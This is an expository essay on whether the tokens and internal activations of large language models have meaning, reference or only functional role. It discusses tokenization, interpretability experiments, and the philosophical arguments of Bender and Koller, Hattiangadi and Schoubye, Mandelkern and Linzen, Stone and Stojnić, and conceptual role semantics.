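# Meaning and functional role of tokens and internal representations in language models

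## How does what a sign means differ from what it does?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its inputs and outputs are tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. Between input and output, it computes with long lists of numbers called activations. Philosophers of language and interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have not settled whether the tokens mean anything as the model uses them, or whether the activations stand for anything. Some philosophers hold that a model's words carry meaning much as a speaker's do. Others hold that the tokens only raise and lower the probabilities of further tokens, and that readers supply the meaning. Agreeing on what the model outputs doesn't settle this dispute, so it helps to understand the computation first.

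### From a sentence to a prediction

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" to explain how researchers test a model's grammar. A competent model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" as the next word, because the subject is "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" comes right before the verb. gpt-oss-120b serves as the example for concrete sizes, and its dimensions appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

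A tokenizer, a program separate from the network, first cuts the text into pieces from a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and replaces each piece with its number in that vocabulary. All five words are common, so the fragment probably becomes five tokens. The model then uses each number to look up an input vector, a row of 2,880 numbers in a table. Every occurrence of a token gets the same row, so the input vector for "cabinet" is the same in a sentence about furniture as in one about government ministers.

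This model adds context in its 36 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention takes a weighted combination of information from earlier positions and mixes it into the vector at one position. A second block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then transforms the result. The vector at "cabinet" starts out generic and can end up reflecting that the phrase is about keys. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. Counting one list per layer for each token, the five-token fragment produces 5 × 36 × 2,880 = 518,400 numbers.

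To predict the next token, the model takes the final vector at the last position, here "cabinet", and computes a score *s* for each of the 201,088 tokens in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of the final vector with that token's row in an output table. The model then divides each exp(*s*) by the sum of exp(*s*) over the whole vocabulary to get P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the previous ones. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

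The arithmetic above doesn't settle whether a language model deals in meanings. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system cannot deal in meanings because it computes next-token probabilities. Next-token prediction was the objective in the first stage of training, but an objective doesn't fully describe what the trained system does. Later training stages add other objectives.

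### A token need not be a word

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts from very short strings and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often until the vocabulary is full. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) explains that frequent words therefore stay whole while rare ones are split into fragments. The algorithm chooses merges by frequency alone, without regard to roots or endings. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) object in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* that the units a model receives often fail to line up with morphemes, the smallest pieces of a word that mean something to people.

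OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4 models and its GPT-5 series share a single vocabulary, according to the documentation of tiktoken-rs, a third-party software library. In that vocabulary, the verb " overshadow", with the space before it, is reportedly one token, number 183289, while " overshadows" reportedly splits into three: " overs", "had" and "ows". An English speaker recognizes these as forms of the same verb, but they share no token, so the model has to learn any connection between them from the contexts where they appear in the training text.

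Models learn to put the fragments of a split word back together, at least for many words. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split 8,933 English words that Meta's open model Llama 2-7B normally receives as single tokens. They compared the activation at the last fragment, near the end of the network, with the activation for the intact word. The model's most probable next token matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of words where the two activations were most alike, and 24% of the time in the fifth where they were least alike.

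Where a word is split matters a good deal. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts sensible continuations such as "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The meaning of the token "d" therefore probably depends on where it appears. The experiment covers only words that also exist as single tokens, because the researchers needed the intact version for comparison, so it doesn't directly show how well a model handles a word like "overshadows" that is always split.

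### Four things called meaning

Arguments about whether a model's words "mean something" often go wrong because people use "mean" for at least four different relations.

The first is reference, the relation between an expression and the thing in the world it picks out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), someone who asserts that Barack Obama is a Democrat uses a name that refers to a particular man. *The essence of reference* (2008) distinguishes the people who refer, their acts of referring, and the words and concepts they use as tools. The distinction matters for language models because a word might keep its link to a thing even when nobody, in the usual sense, is using the word to refer to it.

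Conventional word meaning is what a competent speaker of the language knows about an expression, roughly what a dictionary records. An expression can have this meaning without referring to anything. "Unicorn" has a dictionary entry, though unicorns don't exist. "The keys to the cabinet", typed into a chat window as a test of grammar, is ordinary English, though there may be no cabinet that it is about. When a hotel porter uses the phrase at the front desk, it refers to a particular bunch of keys.

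What a speaker intends can differ from both what a sign means and what it does. Suppose the porter tells a colleague that the keys to the cabinet are on the desk, and he wants the colleague to lock up the silver. The sentence's literal meaning is only that the keys are on the desk. The request comes from the porter's intention and the colleague's ability to recognise it. A model's output can clearly have a literal meaning, at least as written text, but it is contested whether models have the kind of intentions needed to make such a request.

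A fourth sense of meaning is the content of an internal state. A porter who believes that the keys are on the desk is in a state that is about the keys and is false if he left them in the lock. Researchers make a parallel claim about activations when they say that the vector at "cabinet" represents the subject of the sentence as plural. No speaker produces this vector for an audience, and no convention of English covers it, so the first three senses offer little help in deciding whether the claim is true. Millière and Buckner stress that a state with content can be wrong. If the model treats "keys" as singular and predicts "is", we can ask whether an internal state misrepresented the number of the subject or a cause simply had an unwanted effect.

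For each of these senses, one can ask what a sign means or what makes it mean that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* assigns these questions to two kinds of theory. A semantic theory specifies the meanings of the words and sentences of a language, while a metasemantic theory explains what it is about a person or group that gives their symbols those meanings. An older edition of the entry compares this to an anthropologist's work on table manners, where finding out which acts are rude in a certain group is a separate task from explaining how any act comes to be rude. Hardly anyone disputes the semantics of the words a language model prints, for example that "keys" means keys. The dispute is over the metasemantic question of whether anything about the model, its training or the people around it gives the word that meaning when the model prints it.

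### What an item does

The functional role of an item in a computation consists of its causes and effects within that computation. For an input token, the role is its effect on later activations and on the probabilities of later tokens. For an activation, the role includes both the inputs that cause it and its later effects. This definition does not involve truth, reference or understanding.

A password's role does not depend on its meaning. Suppose someone's password is "sunflower". The string opens the account because the login system checks only whether the characters match. "Girasol", the Spanish word for the same plant, does not open it. If the owner changes the password to a random string of letters, that string takes over the whole role of "sunflower", though it has no meaning.

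The meaning of a password such as "sunflower" can still have effects. The owner may have chosen the word because she grows sunflowers and can remember it, in which case its meaning helps explain why that string is on file. A question about an item's role therefore has to specify a system, such as the login software or the owner's mind. The same is true of text from a language model. A reader may understand a word in the ordinary way and act on it, while inside the model the same word affects the computation through properties that have little to do with its dictionary meaning. The word's effect on the computation may also closely match its ordinary meaning, so each case has to be checked.

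To find out what a sign does, researchers usually change a token or an activation and measure what changes afterwards. Busigin and Pinter did this with pairs of split words that end in the same fragment. In one pair, the model reassembles "po" + "or" well and "err" + "or" badly. While the model processed "err" + "or", they replaced one vector, the attention output at the last fragment in the second of the 32 layers, with the corresponding vector from "po" + "or". The late activation then resembled the one for "poor" instead of the one for "error". Across 6,409 such pairs, the swap closed an average of 53% of the gap between the unaltered run and a successful reconstruction of the other word.

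That result identifies the swapped vector's role quite precisely, but a vector can be decisive for an outcome without having that outcome as its content. Busigin and Pinter's measurements are evidence against the claim that this one means "poor". The parts of attention that contribute most write vectors only weakly aligned with the model's vector for the whole word (an average cosine similarity of 0.053, where 1 would be the same direction). On their account, the swapped vector is a small adjustment specific to the first fragment, and the MLP then combines this adjustment with the last fragment to build the word.

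Claims about role are easier to support than claims about meaning, because nearly any token in a prompt changes some output probability. Showing that a token affects the output does not establish what the token means. It takes further evidence to show that the token has this effect because of its meaning.

The contrast between meaning and role is less clear than the password example suggests, because some philosophers hold that a role of the right kind, a place in a network of inferences, is a meaning. A login system connects "sunflower" only to one account, whereas English speakers connect the word to plants, seeds, yellow, summer and oil, and a language model trained on their writing picks up many of the same connections. The distributional hypothesis in linguistics, which goes back to Zellig Harris in 1954, makes a related proposal about learning. It holds that words that occur in similar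 contexts have similar meanings, so a learner could get at meaning through patterns of occurrence. Zimmerman and colleagues argue that language models show such patterns are enough for reasonably human-like language performance, but they grant that the patterns cannot capture everything meaning involves for people, such as memories, feelings and the link to the outer world. A sceptic about meaning can accept the claim about performance without changing their view, because performance is a matter of what a system does.

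### Having a meaning and keeping it

Whether an item has a meaning and whether that meaning stays the same are separate questions that people often confuse. "Cabinet" means one thing to a carpenter and another to a prime minister, and "tomorrow" refers to a different day each day, yet both words are meaningful. A password may play the same role for ten years without ever acquiring a meaning for the login system. So how consistently a token behaves across contexts is, on its own, poor evidence of whether it means anything.

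In a trained language model, a token's input vector is fixed, but the activations at that token vary with the sentence. During training, the input vectors can change too, and a word could in principle start with its ordinary English use and end with a different one. Researchers call such a shift away from ordinary human usage "language drift".

Drift is a particular concern for the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, that many recent models write before their final answer. The gpt-oss models write the trace in a channel labelled "analysis" and the answer shown to the user in another labelled "final". Traces can be very long. OpenAI reports that the smaller gpt-oss model uses over 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem, on average, on the AIME, a mathematics competition. More reasoning also tends to go with better answers. On the 2025 AIME problems, without tools, the larger model's accuracy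 rises from 50.4% at the low reasoning setting to 92.5% at the high one. Each token of the trace becomes input for everything after it, so the trace can affect the answer, but these scores don't show whether it does so through what its words mean in English.

A common way to train such models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, for instance by comparing a number or running tests on code. Attempts that end in a correct answer earn a reward, and the training algorithm makes all their tokens more probable, including those in the reasoning trace. Because the trace itself isn't scored, a clear argument and a muddled one earn the same reward if both reach the right answer, and words that contributed nothing are reinforced along with those that helped. The model begins RLVR with habits learned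 from human text, which may keep its language close to ordinary English for a long time. But the reward does not directly encourage the model to keep using words in the trace with their earlier meanings, and in the traces of some OpenAI models "overshadow" appears in places where no English speaker would put it.

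## Do the words a language model writes refer to anything?

Most people read what a language model writes as ordinary English. If a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Spain and it replies "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the user takes "Madrid" to refer to the city and the sentence to be true. Philosophers and linguists disagree about whether "Madrid" refers to the city when a model produces the word by calculating next-token probabilities.

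### An octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known argument for doubting that a language model's words refer to anything is a thought experiment that the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Gubelmann (2024) retells it in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* before responding to it. Two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and write to each other over a telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at finding patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

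The octopus has what Bender and Koller call form, "any observable realization of language". It lacks any link between the signals and the things A and B write about, so it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick. One day a bear attacks A, who begs for advice on fighting it off with a couple of sticks. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus would give itself away here.

The octopus stands for a language model, and the argument has three premises:

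1. Training on text gives a model only form.
2. Knowing what words mean involves knowing which things in the world they go with.
3. No learner can work that out from form alone.

If all three claims are true, a model trained only on text doesn't know what words mean. The argument depends mostly on the claim that form alone can't teach the link, which the bear example is meant to illustrate.

Gubelmann thinks the octopus's failure to help with the bear is poor evidence that it doesn't understand English. Most people would be no help against a bear either, and we don't conclude that they don't understand the language. He adds two islanders, C and D, who have become world-class bear fighters and write about nothing else. An octopus that listened to them for long enough could give A good advice while still receiving only signals, so the original octopus failed because it lacked text about bears.

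If he's right, the argument no longer gives us reason to expect a model to fail at any particular task. The sceptic has to say that a system could answer every question well and still not know what "stick" means. Gubelmann replies that this worry arises only for people who think of meaning as a mapping from words to things. He prefers theories on which a word's meaning lies in the norms for using it correctly. But the norms for "stick" surely include applying it to sticks, so it isn't obvious that his view avoids the question of how words connect to the world.

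Even if Bender and Koller's premises are all true, they concern what the octopus knows, not what its words refer to. If the octopus sends A the words "pick up the stick", its word "stick" might refer to sticks even if the octopus has no idea what a stick is. To rule that out, a sceptic has to add the premise that a word refers only if whoever produces it has the right state of mind.

### The argument from intentions

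In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. They conclude that what a model writes has no literal meaning, which is a stronger claim than that the model doesn't understand what it writes.

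Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case for tying meaning to intention starts with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners can all see that it's a piece of sports equipment and assume she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention, not her listeners' interpretation, determined which kind of bat her word referred to.

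They treat pronouns the same way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them. They say that if a model with no intentions prints these sentences, there is no fact about who was wearing what.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even "Madrid is the capital of Spain", which isn't ambiguous in any ordinary way, has a meaning only if something selects the conventions that apply to it. In their view, a string of letters has no meaning by itself and could mean something in infinitely many possible languages. Even within English, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear for a Canadian and may be about the back of a car for a Briton. They think the speaker's intention selects the conventions, and that this intention needn't be conscious. On their account, a speaker has an implicit intention to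 say something when the corresponding thought explains why the speaker produces the sentence.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model can't have even such undemanding intentions. They point out that tokenizers cut text without regard to units of meaning, and that training rewards predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs a model had would be about which tokens go together. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, can also process images or protein data, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see nothing in the vectors that marks some of them as standing for words. They add that "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about mammals or sport, so the vector can't determine which is meant.

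The point about "bat" holds for the input vector but not for the later activations. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite studies from 2019 and 2021 as strong evidence that language models encode fine-grained word senses. If a model had one internal state for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and the state it was in explained which sentence it printed, it would have something quite like an implicit intention, at least as Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe such intentions.

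They could reply that such states are also open to many interpretations, and might only track the contexts in which "bat" occurs. I think they can make that reply, but their argument would then depend on what gives an activation its content, which philosophers discuss as the vector grounding problem, and much less on facts about tokenizers and input vectors.

### Learning from meaningless text

If a language model's outputs are meaningless, it is puzzling that they look meaningful and that people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the outputs to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to spell out "A bat is stuck in the window". A person who sees the trail will read it automatically, even if they know how it got there. In effect, the reader pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it, but will agree if pressed that the trail itself has no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye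 call the meaning that readers attribute through this pretence "ersatz" meaning.

Ersatz meaning can be useful. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it prints "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". On the view that the chatbot's words have only ersatz meaning, nothing makes this "bat" refer to the animal. But the sentence is relevant and true only if "bat" is read that way, so a reader who wants to learn something should read it that way. The paper that takes this view gives ChatGPT as its source for the average height of a five-year-old boy.

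This explains why people read the outputs as English, but not why they so often learn something by doing so. Someone who read ant trails as English would learn nothing about bats. The difference must lie in how the model produces its outputs, and the obvious explanation is that it learned from text by people who were writing about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how readers get knowledge from a model, though they hold that it can't be by testimony. If the training text explains why the outputs are informative, the next question is whether it also gives the words their reference.

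### Peano and the ants

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) develops this idea with an example. Luke writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". His sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved that. But it is still a claim about Giuseppe Peano, the Italian mathematician, so Luke's word "Peano" refers to him.

Luke doesn't need to know much about Peano to refer to him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell the example with a student, Lucy, who has seen the name only on an unreliable mathematics webpage. She couldn't tell Peano from any other mathematician, and her only belief about him is false, but they accept that she still refers to him.

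If ants crawling on a beach left tracks in the shape of Luke's sentence, the tracks wouldn't be about Peano, and they wouldn't be false either. Lucy knows barely more about Peano than the ants do, so knowledge can't be the important difference. Her use of the name has the right history. People gave Peano his name, others picked it up from them, and it eventually reached the person who wrote the webpage and then Lucy. This causal-historical account of reference goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke. It is a form of externalism, the view that facts outside a speaker's mind help determine what the speaker's words mean.

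A language model looks more like Lucy than like the ants. Bender and Koller treat the training text as mere form, but Mandelkern and Linzen point out that these forms have histories of meaningful use. People wrote "Peano" in the training text to refer to Peano, and the model prints the name because they did. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's lack of direct contact with the world doesn't show that it fails to refer, though they don't claim to have a decisive argument that its words do refer.

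The main question is what it takes to inherit a reference. Kripke wrote that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, your use of the name is causally linked to the emperor, but you aren't referring to him. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since many speakers couldn't report having it, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that even Lucy's unreflective deference depends on a concept of Peano that she acquired from the webpage, and they deny that models acquire concepts.

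Other philosophers have tried to explain reference without the intention. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace it, because the model's makers built it to continue the patterns of use in its training text. Jessica Pepp goes further and argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a reference, citing cases in which people refer to something involuntarily.

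*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, an essay in the online journal nonsite.org, argues against Koch that training only extracts statistics about word sequences. It compares training to counting the occurrences of "and" in philosophy books, where it doesn't matter what the books say. I don't find the comparison convincing, because counting "and" doesn't teach anyone to use the word, whereas training teaches a model to use "Peano" much as mathematicians do. The essay also relies on ChatGPT's description of its own workings, which is weak evidence.

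It proposes that a model's outputs can be true or false because the designers intended them to be. A bank's automatic email to "Samuel" refers to a particular customer in a similar way, although nobody at the bank had him in mind. Stone and Stojnić explain that this account is harder to apply to chatbots because no designer has decided what a chatbot will refer to in a given reply, whereas the programmers of a form letter decide what it will express.

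Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed a more radical account in 2021 that removes intentions altogether, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye report. On this account, a name used by a system can denote the dominant causal source of the information that the system associates with that name from training. For "Peano", that source would normally be Peano himself.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, while a model has one vector for the name. If a famous boxer is the dominant source, the model would refer to the boxer even when it tells some other Muhammad his credit score. The objection is weaker if later activations distinguish different Muhammads, which researchers could test. But a customer who first appears in the prompt isn't in the training text, so Cappelen and Dever would have to count the prompt as a source too.

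### Borrowed meaning and coined names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view bibliotechnism in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and ask whether it can explain how a model's text has meaning. The view easily explains copied text. Although a photocopier has no intentions, a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because Carson's book was meaningful and copying preserved that meaning.

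Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can have borrowed meaning too. They begin with n-gram models, which choose each word based only on the few words before it, and work up to modern systems. The individual words come from human text. The way the model arranges them also depends on human text, because the process is sensitive to whether someone could understand a string by the conventions of the language.

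Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* text with the same statistical properties as English text would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. But those outputs would presumably be intelligible to speakers of English*, so the example seems to change what the strings mean rather than whether anyone can understand them. An externalist can also accept that two identical models would refer to different things if their training texts had different histories. The examples of Lucy and the ants already show that identical marks can differ in this way.

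Borrowing makes it harder to explain how names that a model makes up could refer. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to give a real historical figure a new name and describe him. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before, so the model can't have inherited that reference from its training text.

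Lederman and Mahowald argue that bibliotechnism can handle such cases only by becoming so complicated that it loses much of its appeal. A simpler explanation is that the model intended to refer to Robespierre. For anyone who gives some credence to interpretationism, the view that a system has whatever beliefs, desires and intentions best explain its behaviour, this is evidence that the model has real intentions.

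The argument assumes that a new name gets its reference from an intention, which Stone and Stojnić reject. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and writes a similar text about "Marion Starlight". The friend hopes to describe Paul Barras, another figure of the Revolution, but mixes up the facts. Stone and Stojnić think the text would still be about Robespierre. I'm less sure, since one could also say that the friend referred to Barras and got his life wrong. But their example does show that the description in the text could fix the reference without an intention, and GPT-4's text contained a fairly full description.

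### Meaning without a speaker's mind

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks that much of this debate starts from the wrong theories. Philosophers have separate theories of how mental states and language get their content, and many discussions of language models apply the theories of mental content. Grindrod agrees that models are not plausible sources of mental content, but denies that this makes their outputs meaningless. A distinctive feature of language is that someone can use a word meaningfully by relying on an existing linguistic system, and he argues that models do this.

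He applies two theories of meaning, Gareth Evans's account of naming practices and Ruth Millikan's functional account. On Evans's account, a model can use an existing name but can't be a "producer" in a naming practice, which is roughly someone whose own dealings with the name's bearer keep the practice supplied with information. A model could then refer to someone with "Peano", but it would be much harder to show that it could do so with "Marion Starlight". The argument fails if, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye maintain, using the system itself requires intentions.

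In a June 2026 paper, Stone and Stojnić argue against sceptics, including Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that chatbot text is meaningful. They present the dispute as three propositions that can't all be true: chatbot text is meaningful, meaningful text requires communicative intentions, and chatbots have no communicative intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first. Cappelen and Dever, in more recent work, reject the third and describe ChatGPT as a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would be. They reject the second proposition instead, arguing that meaning doesn't require such intentions, even in people.

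Their evidence comes from slips of the tongue. Someone in a trivia contest means to say "Cats belong to the family Felidae" but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The sentence is false and the contestant loses the point, because "rats" still refers to rats even though the speaker was thinking of cats and never intended to say "rats."

On their account, a speaker's word is the one that the brain's word-selection process picked out, and its meaning comes from the conventions of the language. Which word it is depends on a chain of use going back to its coining. The account also explains why Sita said something false in the bat example. She selected the word for the animal, whether or not we call that selection an intention. The bat example therefore doesn't favour Hattiangadi and Schoubye, and the rats example counts against the claim that each word needs its own intention.

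Stone and Stojnić offer a similar argument about pronouns. People find "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" defective, and hear "her" as a mistaken way of referring to Reagan. If pronouns referred to whoever the speaker had in mind, listeners should settle on Thatcher, the only woman mentioned. Stone and Stojnić infer that linguistic rules can determine who a pronoun refers to, even when the speaker meant someone else. If similar rules cover Sita's red glasses, a model's sentence about them could have a definite meaning.

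A defender of the intention requirement can reasonably reply that the trivia contestant made a mistake about one word while intending to speak English and answer a question. A slip by someone with so many relevant intentions doesn't show that a system with none could produce a meaningful sentence. Stone and Stojnić answer by comparing such a system to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though the program doesn't intentionally follow the rules. The comparison seems reasonable to me, but the example still involves human intentions, because people set up the program to play chess and agree to treat its outputs as moves.

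Stone and Stojnić's view also requires a model to select items that connect in the right way to the words in its training text, as a person's brain selects words it learned from other people. A model that produced matching strings by some unrelated process would be like a wave that leaves the letters of "Spain" in the sand. Stone and Stojnić think that models usually meet this condition, but they mention a possible exception in "glitch tokens", which can reliably trigger faulty behaviour when they appear in a prompt. In such a case, they say, a string in the output might be a different word from the one it looks like, or no word at all.

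### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, compares five positions from the literature and defends a sixth. He distinguishes inferential semantics, which is about how pieces of text relate to each other, from referential semantics, which is about how text relates to the world. Someone who can infer "she bought a vehicle" from "she bought a car" has some inferential semantics, even if they have never seen a car.

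| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Internal mapping | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal representations mirror the structure of other representations of the world |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes, because the model's words have the right outside history |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only for models that have learned from human feedback |
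| Søgaard's position | Yes | Yes, through both internal structure and outside history |

Søgaard places Bender and Koller in the syntax-only group, but suspects they really hold the inference-only view. He finds it odd to deny that models have learned relations between expressions, since models are too small to memorise most of their training text and can handle text they haven't seen.

Models trained on different languages arrange their words in similar geometric patterns, and researchers have used this similarity to extract bilingual dictionaries without giving the computer any translated examples. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or inferential semantics.

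The argument depends on that conditional, and I doubt that it's true. If "dog" is related to other English words much as "Hund" is related to other German words, a program could match the two from those relations alone, even if neither word were connected to a dog. Søgaard partly allows for this by distinguishing a weak form of referential semantics, which relates words to some representation of the world, from a strong form, which relates them to the world itself. He claims empirical support for at least the weak form. A link between two sets of word vectors still falls short of what Luke has when he writes "Peano".

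Søgaard argues against the chatbots-only position by imagining a model so good that training on human feedback leaves it unchanged. On that position, the model's words would refer after the training but not before, even though the two versions are identical. He finds this absurd. But externalists already accept that two identical marks can differ in reference because of their histories, and Søgaard himself gives outside history a role. A better challenge to the chatbots-only view is to ask why human feedback should matter so much more than the human text that came before it.

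He himself holds that reference depends partly on a model's internal structure and partly on how words have been used outside the model. A colour word might refer mainly through internal structure, since colours have rich relations of similarity that text can reveal. A proper name is more likely to depend on a chain of use, because nothing about the word "Peano" or the words around it singles out one man unless somebody has used the name for him.

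## Can a token's place in the system be its meaning?

According to conceptual role semantics, a word's meaning is its place in a network of inferences and associations. The word "and", for example, doesn't refer to an object, and someone who can make inferences like the one from "it's cold and it's raining" to "it's raining" seems to have little left to learn about it. If the theory is also right about other words, there is little difference between meaning and role, and a language model's tokens could mean something without any link to things in the world.

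### Rules, contrasts and counts

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a view on which two rules fix the meaning of "and". The introduction rule lets a speaker who accepts A and accepts B infer "A and B". The elimination rule lets a speaker who accepts "A and B" infer A, and also B. To mean conjunction by "and" is to be disposed to reason in these ways, whether or not the speaker could state the rules.

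Conceptual role is narrower than functional role. A password's power to open an account, for example, is no part of its conceptual role.

Words can also get their meanings jointly, through their relations to one another. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) borrow an example from the philosopher Ned Block, the equation *f = ma*. It relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining any of them. Most people can't say what a force ultimately is, but their thoughts about the equation are still meaningful.

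The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure had a related idea, which he called the value of a sign. English has "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for its meat, whereas French uses "mouton" for both. "Mouton" and "sheep" can refer to the same animal, but they differ in value because English also has the word "mutton".

Saussure's theory concerns contrasts between signs, while the distributional hypothesis concerns which words occur together. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) illustrates the hypothesis with an invented table of how often pairs of words occur near each other.

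| | "paws" | "bark" | "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row is a vector. The cosine similarity of two rows is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 0.61 for "cat" and "dog" but only 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". "Cat" and "dog" score highly because they share neighbours such as "paws", even if they never appear in the same sentence.

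Words can share neighbours and still support different inferences, though. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, but "the soup is hot" rules out "the soup is cold". A model that predicts text well presumably has to learn this difference too, so it could learn conceptual role from distribution without the two being identical. Grindrod and colleagues also acknowledge that meaning may explain distribution, rather than the reverse. Perhaps "dog" occurs near "bark" because of what it already means, in which case the co-occurrence counts are only evidence of its meaning.

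### From postage stamps to vectors

Piantadosi and Hill use conceptual role to answer Bender and Koller's octopus argument. The argument assumes that a word's meaning depends on its reference, and Piantadosi and Hill think many ordinary words are counterexamples. One is "postage stamp". A country could have stamps made of glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possible stamps in advance, so people can't understand the term by grasping the collection of things it refers to. They know roughly that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

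In their view, a model that finds it probable that "postage stamps" are "affixed" to "letters" so that they can be "delivered" has acquired some important pieces of this role. They think a model can learn such roles from text because people's own conceptual roles produced the text, much as a scientist can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements.

A model that reproduces people's conceptual roles may have concepts, just as a machine that reproduces the steps of addition really does add. A sceptic could object that a theory of gravity doesn't attract anything, so a model of conceptual roles needn't have any concepts, but roles may be different from gravity. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a logical symbol means "and" if it interacts in the right way with symbols for "true" and "false", whatever material the system uses. They conclude that researchers can't tell which meanings a model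 has from its training data and architecture, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Much of their evidence, however, is that models succeed at tasks such as answering questions and extending stories, which is only indirect evidence about those internal relations.

Other writers apply Saussure's terms to language models. For Saussure, a sign joins a signifier, its form, to a signified, its concept, and the link between the two is arbitrary. In *Language Models as Semiotic Machines*, Vromen (2024) matches the signifier with the token and the signified with the token's position in the model's vector space. An ordinary character code stores only the signifier, since the number for a letter carries no information about what any word means. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) likewise calls a single vector "just a bunch of numbers" that becomes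 meaningful only in relation to other vectors.

The match isn't perfect, since tokens such as "ows", a fragment of "overshadows", have positions in the space but no obvious concept to go with them. Saussure also regarded language as the property of a community, so Vromen treats language models as models of language, not of minds. Like a dictionary, a vector space could describe the community's system of signs very accurately without the model itself meaning anything by them.

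*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) concedes that reducing a word's content to its relations with its neighbours seems implausible at first, but argues that the success of language models justifies the assumption in hindsight. Their success certainly justifies the assumption as a way of building models. Whether that success also justifies the assumption as a theory of meaning depends on how well the theory stands up to objections.

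### Are the rules only templates?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye are willing to grant that conceptual role semantics is right about logical words and that models follow the rules for "and", but they still deny that a model's "and" means anything. The rules are only templates, with A and B as blanks. An AND gate, a component of electronic circuits, fits the same templates because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The 1 and 0 could be high and low voltage, or a bright and a dim lamp, and nobody thinks the gate means "and" by its output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's "and" expresses conjunction only if the strings on either side express propositions, which are contents that can be true or false.

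Their claim that the strings lack meaning relies on their earlier argument that models lack the necessary intentions. Someone who rejects that argument has no new reason here to accept the claim. A conceptual role theorist can also reply that the rules for "and" were never supposed to be enough on their own. "It's raining" has its own role, since it supports "the streets are wet" and conflicts with "there isn't a cloud in the sky". The strings that fill the blanks in a model's "and" sentences have many such connections, whereas an AND gate has nothing comparable.

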